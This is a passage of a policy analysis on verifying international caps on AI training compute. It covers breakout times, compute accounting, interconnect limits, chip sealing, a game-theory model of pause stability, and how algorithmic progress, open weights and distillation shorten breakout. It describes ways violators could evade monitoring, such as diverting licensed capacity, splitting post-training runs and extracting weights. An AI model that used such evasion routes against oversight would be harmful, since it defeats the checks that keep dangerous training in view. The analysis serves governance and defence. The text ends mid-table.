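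The later dispute over Iran's breaches of the nuclear deal took even longer. Almost six years passed between the first breaches that the IAEA verified, in July 2019, and the Israeli and US air strikes of June 2025. Confirmation took very little of this time, since inspectors were already measuring Iran's stockpile. The United States had already left the deal, and governments spent most of the time on diplomacy and sanctions. Both cases show that a confirmed violation doesn't lead automatically to a decision, but they don't show how fast governments could act if they believed that a model able to cause a global catastrophe was weeks away.

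Chip export controls are a more recent example. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes US Commerce Department guidance on a loophole that may have let Chinese companies buy restricted chips for their subsidiaries abroad. The guidance allows companies that bought such hardware without a licence to keep using it until further notice. If authorities treated an illegal training run the same way, it would finish.

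The last stage depends on who controls the site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator in a monitored facility can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. A hidden site in a cooperative country requires something like a police raid. If the government itself is behind the project, other countries can use only sanctions or force. Sanctions can change a government's calculations over months or years, so they are poorly suited to stopping a run that will end in 29 days.

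### Delays inside governments

*A Narrow Path* would give independent national regulators the power to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. One critic of the plan expected these regulators to have trouble in China at almost every stage of the response. Chinese regulators depend on the political leadership, and the country's two main AI regulators tend to enforce rules in campaigns, which leaves enforcement selective and uneven. A regulator under pressure might accept an incomplete report on a training run, then another, until a company was close to building a forbidden model.

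Local officials could cause further delay. The central government rewards them for growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company in their region. The critic's best evidence comes from China's air-pollution plan of 2013 to 2017. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

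Smog is very different from AI, and Beijing might watch a project much more closely if it considered the project a threat to national security. The smog case also shows that the central government can overcome local resistance when it wants to. The problem is harder if the national government no longer wants to comply, because a central inspection team would then help hide the run. The critic thinks such a change becomes more likely as China learns to make its own advanced chips.

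The critic's remedies would mostly speed up detection and confirmation. China's civil nuclear industry already accepts IAEA inspections alongside those of its own regulators, who answer to Communist Party-led ministries. An AI agreement could likewise rely on competent inspectors and outside verification instead of requiring regulators to be formally independent. It could also send equipment and trainers to local authorities, which would give the international body a tactful way to observe them.

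None of this is unique to China. The critic thinks the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to international rules, and the Commerce Department's guidance shows that American regulators also make exceptions. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may defeat an agreement before technical limits do, but they leave these disputes out of their analysis. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so their results are better read as a best case for detection than as a forecast.

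An agreement can remove some delay by settling the response in advance. It could set a deadline of a few days for admitting inspectors and treat a refusal as a violation. It could also specify penalties that take effect without another vote once a violation is confirmed. A powerful state could still ignore these terms, but other governments wouldn't have to start negotiating a response while the chips were running.

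### How extra months improve the odds

A longer run gives authorities more chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding a hidden site each month, independent of other months. The chance that they miss it for n months is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that they find it within that time is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 27% for 3 months, 72% for 12 and 98% for 36.

Finding the site in the last week of a run is too late, however, because the authorities still have to confirm the violation, decide what to do and act. If those stages take six months, the authorities must find a year-long run in its first six months to stop it before it finishes. The table shows the effect of this delay. The 10% is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

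| Breakout time | Chance of finding the site before the run ends | Chance of finding it with 6 months left | Chance of finding it with 12 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 72% | 47% | 0% |
| 24 months | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 36 months | 98% | 96% | 92% |

If the authorities need six months to act, lengthening a run from one year to two nearly doubles their chance of stopping it, but going from two years to three adds much less. If they need a year, a one-year breakout time gives them no chance, while a three-year breakout time gives them a 92% chance. If they took as long as they did over Natanz, even three years would be too short.

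It is generous to assume that the chance of discovery each month is independent of earlier months. If a hidden site goes unrecognised in satellite images in January, it will probably go unrecognised in February too, because the building looks the same. Suppose that half of all hidden sites have a 20% chance of discovery each month and the other half are so well hidden that they have none. The average chance in the first month is still 10%, but the authorities would have found only 47% of the sites after a year and 50% after three years. Extra time helps them find careless violators but not the most capable ones, who are the most important for a cap to stop.

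The chance of discovery also changes during a project. It is probably highest while the violator is buying chips and fitting out the building, and lower once the machines are running. Over a long run, it may rise again as employees leave and more people learn about the project. Slower runs also use smaller sites, which are harder to see. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about three years on 2,600 H100s, but those chips draw only 2.6 MW, less power than one of the data centres that Clymer's classifier missed. The extra months might add little to the total chance of discovery if the chance in each month were much smaller.

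Trying new detection methods would help more than repeating old ones. If satellites have missed a site for a year, another year of images may add almost nothing, but an audit of chip sales or an interview with a former employee gives the authorities a new chance to find it.

### Whether one year is long enough

A proposal published online in September 2026 adapts the logic of the Iran deal to an AI pause and recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. Breakout time here is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that can help people carry out biological attacks.

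The longer target allows for error, because nobody can predict how much each advance in AI will speed up the next. The proposal's author would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one year and get four months. The author thinks a year would give slow institutions time to react, since many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year, but admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary.

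Authorities have good reasons to ask for more time than the United States sought from Iran. AI has no equivalent of the months of weapons work that follow enrichment, and the nuclear target did not include time to find a secret plant. A one-year target for AI would have to cover detection and everything that followed.

However, the margin for error is smaller than it looks. If the authority assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation but the violator trains in 8-bit at 60%, a run expected to take three years takes only one. That uses up the whole margin, leaving none to allow for better training methods.

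How much risk to accept is a political judgement, as was the number of inspections in 1963. A government that trusts its intelligence agencies and has agreed on a response in advance might reasonably accept a year of breakout time, but one that expects a long argument at the Security Council would need several years.

Choosing a target for hidden hardware means deciding how many chips may go missing. If 10²⁶ FLOP must take at least three years, even in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, all violators together may have no more than 2,600 H100s, because they could pool their sites. That is about 0.013% of the world's 20.2 million chips. The most optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range is 0.1%, nearly eight times as much. If the danger began only at 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit would be about 26,000 chips, or 0.13%, and a very successful search might just keep the number of missing chips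 below it.

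## Illegal runs on licensed hardware

A violator who already runs a large data centre legally doesn't need hidden chips. A company licensed to serve customers could switch its hardware to training a forbidden model, or a government could take over the site and do the same. Because neither has to buy chips or construct a building, much of the evidence that might expose a hidden site would never exist.

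Declared sites also have far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has the throughput of 1,475,000 H100s, more than any other known site. The largest site in the table outside the United States is in Inner Mongolia, with a figure from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The times come from the formula for duration, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

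| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 2 days | 20 days |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days | 28 days |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 3.5 days | 35 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 36 days | 357 days |

Training in 8-bit could halve these times. Colossus 2 would exceed a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, like MIRI's, after 28 minutes.

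The estimates are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the throughput estimate were off by the same factor, 10²⁶ FLOP on Colossus 2 could take anywhere from 34 to 66 hours. Keeping utilisation at 40% across so many chips would probably also be hard, but even at 10% the run would take only eight days.

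Diverting a whole site would attract attention. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI, and they would notice if their computing power disappeared. A violator could attract less attention by diverting a tenth of the site, and that tenth would still complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days.

A cap on undeclared clusters does not slow such a run. Lowering MIRI's limit for unmonitored sites from 16 H100-equivalents to one would leave every time in the table unchanged. A cap on the licensed site would work, but making 10²⁶ FLOP take a year would require limiting the site to 8,000 H100-equivalents, only 0.5% of what Colossus 2 has. Authorities who want to keep large data centres open therefore have to control what the chips do.

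### Inspectors, records and repeated calculations

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think they could begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This establishes how much hardware a site has, but inspectors can't tell training from inference by looking at the chips. Having inspectors on site shortens response time, though it doesn't make an illegal run take longer. Someone is already in the building to follow up a warning and, if the agreement allows it, cut the power.

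In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the operator logs its chips' work and a verifier checks the log. The operator then shows that the chip-hours the log doesn't account for are too few for a forbidden run.

The share of a site's work that the verifier has not confirmed determines breakout time. If the verifier has confirmed 99% of the work at Colossus 2, a hidden run can use at most 1% of the site's capacity and takes at least a hundred times as long as it would on the whole site.

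| Share of Colossus 2's capacity that nobody has verified | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 days | 20 days |
| 10% | 20 days | 196 days |
| 1% | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| 0.1% | 5.4 years | 54 years |

Verified records thus have the same effect as a throughput cap, without taking chips away from lawful users. But the records must be very accurate, because the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve would leave room at Colossus 2 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days.

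To check the log, a verifier can repeat some of the declared work on other chips and compare the results. Suppose a hidden run makes up 1% of a site's work and the operator has logged it as something else. If the verifier repeats k randomly chosen tasks, the chance that at least one is from the hidden run is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or 95% for 300 tasks. Checking 300 tasks a month would probably expose the run in its first month, more than five months before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes that repeating a falsely logged task always reveals the mismatch.

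The verifier also needs evidence recorded when the original work was done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures all traffic in and out of a cluster and stores a time-stamped hash of it (a short code that changes if the data changes). The operator must later show that its declared work matches the hashes. This could establish that a cluster did no undeclared work, but authorities would still need to check that the declared work was legal.

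*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a second, independent check with physical sensors. If the chips were also doing undeclared work, the declared work would seem slower than necessary, or the chips would draw more power than the declared work required.

These methods are at an early stage. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research and development. Repeating a company's work requires a data centre that both sides trust to keep the company's secrets, which they called "a tall order". *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, notes that AI chips don't always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation. Developers might therefore have to redesign their software before verifiers could compare results reliably.

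### Limits on connections between chips

Another safeguard is to limit communication between groups of chips, because training needs much more of it than inference. Developers usually train a large model as many copies at once, each on its own group of chips. The groups must keep exchanging *gradients*, the adjustments to the model's parameters that each copy calculates. During inference, each copy can serve customers without exchanging data with the others. An authority could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones between groups.

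Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by a MIRI researcher, tested this idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They first estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, each group of chips has to send and receive about 1.3 trillion bytes of gradients per step, which is on the order of 100 billion bytes per second if a step takes ten seconds. For inference, a group of 72 chips needs only 1.4 million bytes per second if each chip produces 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token.

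Their experiment used two machines with two A100s each. Training two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text queries took around 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images used the most bandwidth of any kind of inference, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of one megabyte per second therefore allowed all the inference they tried, apart from initially loading a model, which needs an exception. They concluded that a hard limit at that level would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

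They also tested DiLoCo, a training method that reduces communication by having each group work alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell about a hundredfold. But the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor flagged.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a hundredfold slowdown as an example of what a reasonable limit would achieve. That would extend a 10²⁶ FLOP run on Colossus 2 from 2 days to 196, and a 10²⁷ FLOP run from 20 days to more than five years. But they did not measure this slowdown on a large cluster, and they acknowledge that four chips and small models are a poor substitute for a production data centre. Their monitor also ran as software on the operator's own machines, so it could build confidence in a cooperative company but doesn't yet provide evidence that a rival government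 should trust.

Lucid Computing estimates a larger slowdown for a more restrictive design. The design would divide a data centre into pods just big enough to serve today's largest models, limit each pod's outside connection to one gigabit per second and assign customers' requests to pods at random. Training a model ten times the size of the current frontier would then take at least 350 times as long. A connection ten times as fast would cut the slowdown to a factor of 35. The company had not built or tested the design when it published the estimate, which came from an AI research tool.

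Neither design prevents training inside a single group. By Lucid Computing's figures, one pod of 72 modern chips performs 2.9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP/s. It would take 11 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but 40 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Connection limits therefore enforce a high training limit much better than a low one. They may also do little to restrict reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave that question for later work.

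A site licensed to train models needs fast connections, so authorities would have to rely on checking records and rerunning calculations there. They could make this easier by concentrating lawful training in a few buildings and limiting connections everywhere else.

### Switching chips off

The simplest safeguard is to switch chips off and seal the racks or their power supply. Inspectors then don't need to know anything about the software, because a broken seal is a violation in itself. If 90% of Colossus 2 were under seal, the remaining chips would take 20 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and 196 days to perform 10²⁷.

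These times apply only while the seals are intact. A government that expelled the inspectors and restarted the sealed chips could complete a run in two days, plus the time needed to bring the site into operation. Other governments would have only that long to decide on a response and carry it out. Records and repeated calculations would not help, because they detect secret violations and this one would be obvious from the start. Protection would have to come from physical changes that take a long time to reverse, such as removing the cables between groups of chips or moving the sealed chips to another country.

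Sealing is also the most wasteful option, since nobody can use the chips while they are off. The chips also remain available for training when the cap ends. Sealing is most useful as an emergency measure while authorities install something better.

### The model in Agreements Have a Clock

Even good safeguards may weaken during a long pause as the two sides accumulate hardware. Gan models how this could end a pause agreement between two countries. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and installed compute doubles every six months while both countries continue safety research.

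If the follower secretly resumes, it progresses through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. This spread of knowledge closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. Its effect fades as the gap narrows, so *catch-up time*, the time the follower needs to match the leader, starts at 12 months rather than six.

More compute speeds up the follower's own research but not the spread of knowledge. After two years, the follower therefore has 16 times as much compute and does its own research four times as fast, but its catch-up time has only halved, to 5.7 months.

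Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. Each assigns a value to four outcomes:

- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other country advances

Monitoring produces an average of m findings a month when someone is cheating, and it costs each country 27m. If a finding comes in time, the victim resumes its own programme and both countries get the value of a race. Secret advances stop being worthwhile when

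m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / response window = 0.383 / response window

The *response window* is the time available to catch the violation and react. If a follower cheats, the window equals the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme.

Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The shortest response window that satisfies both conditions, which Gan calls the *critical window*, is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. In the main example, where the leader can restart without delay, catch-up time falls below the critical window 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

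The date is very sensitive to some assumptions:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the limit of what the model covers) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
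| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |

For comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years. The numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control, and chose the monitoring cost for illustration. The response window also depends on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first after the pause ends, even if the follower has cheated from the beginning. If reaching that milestone first is what matters, the follower gains much less from cheating.

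The threat to restart also lacks credibility if a race is so dangerous that a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join it. This is true at first in the wider scenario that Gan uses for the rest of the model, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the main example. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Both countries would then support the pause only until month 10.4.

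More importantly for a compute cap, deterring a violation is easier than catching one. At Gan's minimum level of monitoring, a secret programme has a 68% chance of success, but a potential cheater complies because the remaining 32% chance of a race outweighs the prize. Stopping a determined violator takes much more monitoring. To hold the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, Gan's formula requires 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each country 5.2 when it gains only 1.5 from cooperating. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by a factor of about three and a half before both countries would fund it.

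### Freezing the stock or speeding up the response

In Gan's model, a cap on the total stock of chips would keep catch-up time from falling to the critical window, at least until better algorithms had the same effect as more chips. Catch-up time would also start out longer, since even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it from 12 to 13.3 months.

A frozen stock would make verification easier too. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by 2028. If verifiers can't account for 1% of a site's capacity, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 196 days at Colossus 2 but only 78 at Hyperion. For the run to take 196 days at Hyperion, verifiers would have to reduce the unverified share to 0.4%. Counting chips as they leave a few factories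 is probably easier than making every audit more accurate each year.

Freezing the stock of chips doesn't create any breakout time by itself. Colossus 2 could still finish a forbidden run in two days. In January 2026, *The Decoder* reported that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents (*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Without other safeguards, a cap on the stock would have to remove 99.95% of them to make a 10²⁶ FLOP training run take a year.

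The case for letting the stock of chips grow is that most of what chips do for customers is lawful and harmless, and that the follower's advantage from extra hardware matters only if verification or the response is too slow. In Gan's model, small improvements have large effects. Monitoring that cost 17% less would keep the pause viable until month 24, and cutting the time needed to restart from two months to zero would add eight months. New data centres could also open with gateways, slow connections between groups and tamper-resistant meters, while old ones would have to be altered to add them.

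No committee can meet, weigh the evidence and order a shutdown before a two-day run ends. Stopping such a run would require either chips that shut off unless someone renews their permission, as under a metered licence, or inspectors with standing orders to cut the power as soon as monitoring fails. Governments may hesitate to accept either, because a false alarm could interrupt services that millions of people use.

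The evidence so far favours freezing the stock of chips first. The best published test of connection limits used only four chips, and Lucid Computing's stricter design had not been built. Verification at full scale may work less well than its developers expect, and authorities can more easily allow extra chips later than remove chips already installed. The cap could still let owners replace old hardware with new chips of the same total throughput, so that chips with better safeguards gradually spread.

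Once verifiers had tested their methods on large data centres, the authority could let the stock of declared chips grow as verification became more accurate. It might let the stock double when verifiers had halved the share of computing they couldn't account for. The total amount of unaccounted computing would then stay the same, and so would the breakout time for hidden work on those chips. Companies that wanted more hardware would have a reason to pay for better verification.

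## How better algorithms and existing models shorten the time

A cap limits how fast a violator can compute, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 H100-equivalents take a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods produce the same abilities with a third of the compute a year later, the run takes four months on the same chips. After another year of such progress, it takes six weeks. Breakout time therefore shrinks even if everyone obeys the cap, and counting chips would not reveal the change.

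Existing models shorten the time further, because a violator who has a copy of a capable model, or can collect its outputs, doesn't have to start from nothing.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

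*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which policy papers usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six, also from a 2024 study.

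Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a faster rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with compute needs falling sixfold each year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. To estimate how much extra compute alone raises ability, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods and data. The range around the sixfold estimate was 1 to 50, mainly because results differed so much between the families, which had only four models each. The first two implied falls of about five- and fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 implied twentyfold.

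MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute used to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released about seven and a half months earlier while using roughly a tenth of its training compute.

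| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Frontier models, without distilled ones |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold, with a best guess of 20 | 2 to 200 | The cheapest model at each level of ability |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of new abilities. Ho and colleagues also left out *distilled* models, which learn from the outputs of other models. MIRI included them because it wanted to know how quickly others can match an ability that somebody has already achieved, and they can use existing models to do so.

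MIRI's method is also sensitive to unusual models. One critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that its estimates of the annual fall in compute needed ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, depending on the level of ability and the data. The critic suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which took a lot of compute for their abilities, were inflating the result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The two then made similar forecasts of how much the compute needed to reach one test score would fall over the next year. The author expected a 20-fold fall, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

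The critic's other doubts are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Newer models also use more compute to reason when they answer, and the estimate counts only training compute. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

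The relevant rate for a cap depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. MIRI's faster rate applies if a government is worried about an ability that current models have, such as helping with biological weapons, because a violator only has to catch up. The slower rates are a better guide for superintelligence, since there is no existing model to copy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar gap. Over the period it covers, improvements that all developers shared made training only 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold.

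All these rates come from years when hardware was growing quickly, and progress might slow under a cap. The research group MIT FutureTech found in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training came from innovations that help more in larger runs. In one of the group's comparisons, which Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

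Researchers without much hardware may also fail to notice which methods work. Until 2022, developers used a mistaken rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake took years to correct partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

A cap of 8,000 H100s would still allow large experiments, including a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in five weeks. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap would probably slow the search for better methods without stopping it.

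### The longest run worth starting

Because methods keep improving, a very long training run can be a waste of time. A developer who starts a five-year run today may finish after a rival who waits two years and uses better methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to calculate the longest run that makes sense.

Suppose progress makes each unit of training effort more productive at a continuous rate g. If productivity triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. A run that starts at time S and must finish by time T then achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

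e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero shows that the product is largest when

T − S = 1/g

Any run longer than 1/g achieves less by the deadline than one that starts later.

Sevilla and colleagues first calculated a limit of 3.6 years by considering only improvements in computing power per dollar. Adding Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic improvement shortened the limit to 1.2 years. Sevilla and colleagues already thought that some kinds of algorithms were improving faster than that rate. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recalculated the limit with newer rates and included growth in spending.

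| Calculation | Chips per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1.32× a year | 1.72× a year | not included | 14.6 months |
| Epoch AI, later update | 1.35× | 3× | not included | 8.6 months |
| Rahman, without regulation | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Rahman, under an agreement like MIRI's | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 24 months |

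Rahman gets 4.5 months by adding the three continuous rates, which total 2.67 a year, and taking the inverse. Epoch AI left spending out of its update because it believes developers can add new chips during a run rather than delay the start until they have a bigger budget.

The last row depends on how well an agreement would work. MIRI's agreement is meant to stop progress in algorithms and hardware, but Rahman thinks a partial reduction is more realistic and chose the rates after corresponding with the people who drafted it. As an agreement slows progress more, a violator gains less by waiting and has more reason to start a long secret run immediately. Authorities who succeed in slowing research should therefore expect to look for runs that last two years.

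### The earliest finish under a fixed cap

Under a fixed throughput cap, a violator can't gain speed from newer chips or a larger budget, so g includes only improvements in algorithms. The cap's designer needs to know how soon a violator could finish if it started at the best time. The formulas and figures below adapt Sevilla and colleagues' reasoning to answer this. They are original calculations, not published estimates.

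Suppose a run would take D years under the cap with today's methods. If the violator waits S years, the requirement falls by a factor of e^(gS), so the violator finishes after

S + D × e^(−gS)

The total is smallest when the run itself lasts exactly 1/g, which means waiting ln(gD)/g years before starting. The earliest finish is then

(1 + ln(gD)) / g

This applies only if gD is greater than 1. Otherwise, the violator does best to start immediately, and the run takes the full D years.

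If the compute needed for a training run falls threefold each year, a nominal five-year run has gD = 5.5. The violator waits 19 months and then trains for 11, finishing in about two and a half years.

| Time with today's methods | Needs fall 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 11 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 20 months | 15 months | 11 months |
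| 5 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 years | 5.9 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

Stricter hardware caps add much less delay when algorithms improve quickly. With today's algorithms, halving the permitted hardware would lengthen a five-year training run to ten years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same change delays the earliest possible finish by less than eight months.

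The authorities have even less time than the table shows. Waiting is legal, so breakout time in the five-year example is only the 11 months of training. A violator who waits three years instead of 19 months finishes later but trains illegally for only 68 days.

The formula also assumes that the violator uses the same method throughout a run. Commenters on *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save their progress and can resume with improved software. If a violator could adopt every improvement as soon as it appeared, without losing any earlier work, the finish time would be ln(1 + gD)/g, the same formula that applies to a violator who keeps adding chips. A nominal five-year run would then take 1.7 years. Some improvements require a new design or different data from the start, so the run would probably take between 1.7 and 2.5 years.

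These results assume that violators learn about new methods as quickly as everyone else, which is realistic while researchers publish their work. A violator who had to discover every improvement alone, on a small amount of hardware, would benefit much less from waiting.

### Starting from an existing model

Training produces a file of parameters, called the model's *weights*, which anyone with access can copy. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. It also points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

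Some companies publish their models' weights, so a violator can download them. The September 2026 online proposal to adapt the Iran deal's logic to AI estimates that open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Closed weights can also leak. *The Closing Window* warns that an AI developer could try to extract weights from its own secure hardware, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider.

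A copied model works like Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, because someone has already done part of the work. Post-training could save much more time. In Epoch AI's table of estimates, early reasoning models show a gain on some science and mathematics tests equivalent to roughly ten times the training compute. Developers produce these models largely through reinforcement learning. On 8,000 H100s, going from 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training to 10²⁷ would take another nine years. If a violator could get the same improvement from 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the training would take less than five months, even at 10% utilisation.

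But a tenfold gain on mathematics tests doesn't mean a tenfold gain on every task, and developers of current models have already used many of these techniques. Epoch AI thinks there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how quickly the gains are growing.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers to many questions, so a violator doesn't need the existing model's weights. Epoch AI mentions an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took only 3% of its training compute. If that ratio held for frontier models, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI would allow, could nearly reproduce a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only a rough indication, because DistilBERT was tiny by current standards.

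Distillation mainly helps a violator catch up. Epoch AI notes that it doesn't give access to abilities beyond those of the original model. A violator who wants a model more dangerous than any existing one would still have to train further, though from a better starting point.

### How much a pre-training limit covers

A limit that counted only pre-training would miss most of these shortcuts. Someone could download a powerful open model and spend any amount of compute on reinforcement learning without breaking the limit. For a distilled model, the limit would count only that model's own training, even though its abilities depended on the much larger run that produced the original.

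Authorities could instead count all the compute ever spent on a model and its predecessors. But any model that exceeded the limit before the agreement would still be over it, so even a hospital that adapted one to its own records would be breaking the law.

MIRI deals with this by setting a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, a tenth of its limit for new training runs. The limit also applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, and MIRI invites exemptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

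A 10²³ FLOP limit that covers reinforcement learning on downloaded models is an improvement over a limit on pre-training alone, but it is hard to enforce because the amount of compute is so small. Sixteen unregistered H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would reach the limit in 73 days at 50% utilisation, or in about a year at the 10% utilisation more typical of reinforcement learning. A monitored data centre with 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s would reach it in 17 minutes.

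The limit would also have to cover all post-training on a model and its copies together. Otherwise, a violator could divide a long programme into ten stages that each stayed just below 10²³ FLOP. Distillation complicates the count because producing the training examples is a form of inference. If regulators leave this inference out of the total, a violator can do much of the work on machines licensed to serve customers. To include it, they would need a way to distinguish answers intended for training from ordinary ones.

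Even a well-enforced limit on post-training weakens as methods improve. MIRI would ban research on better methods and let the authorities change the thresholds, so the limit's long-term value depends on how well both measures work.

### Lowering the cap

The most direct response to falling compute needs is to lower the cap at the same rate. Suppose an authority wants the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run to take one year. The cap would start at 8,000 H100-equivalents, and the table shows how far it must then fall.

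| Years after the cap begins | Needs fall 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
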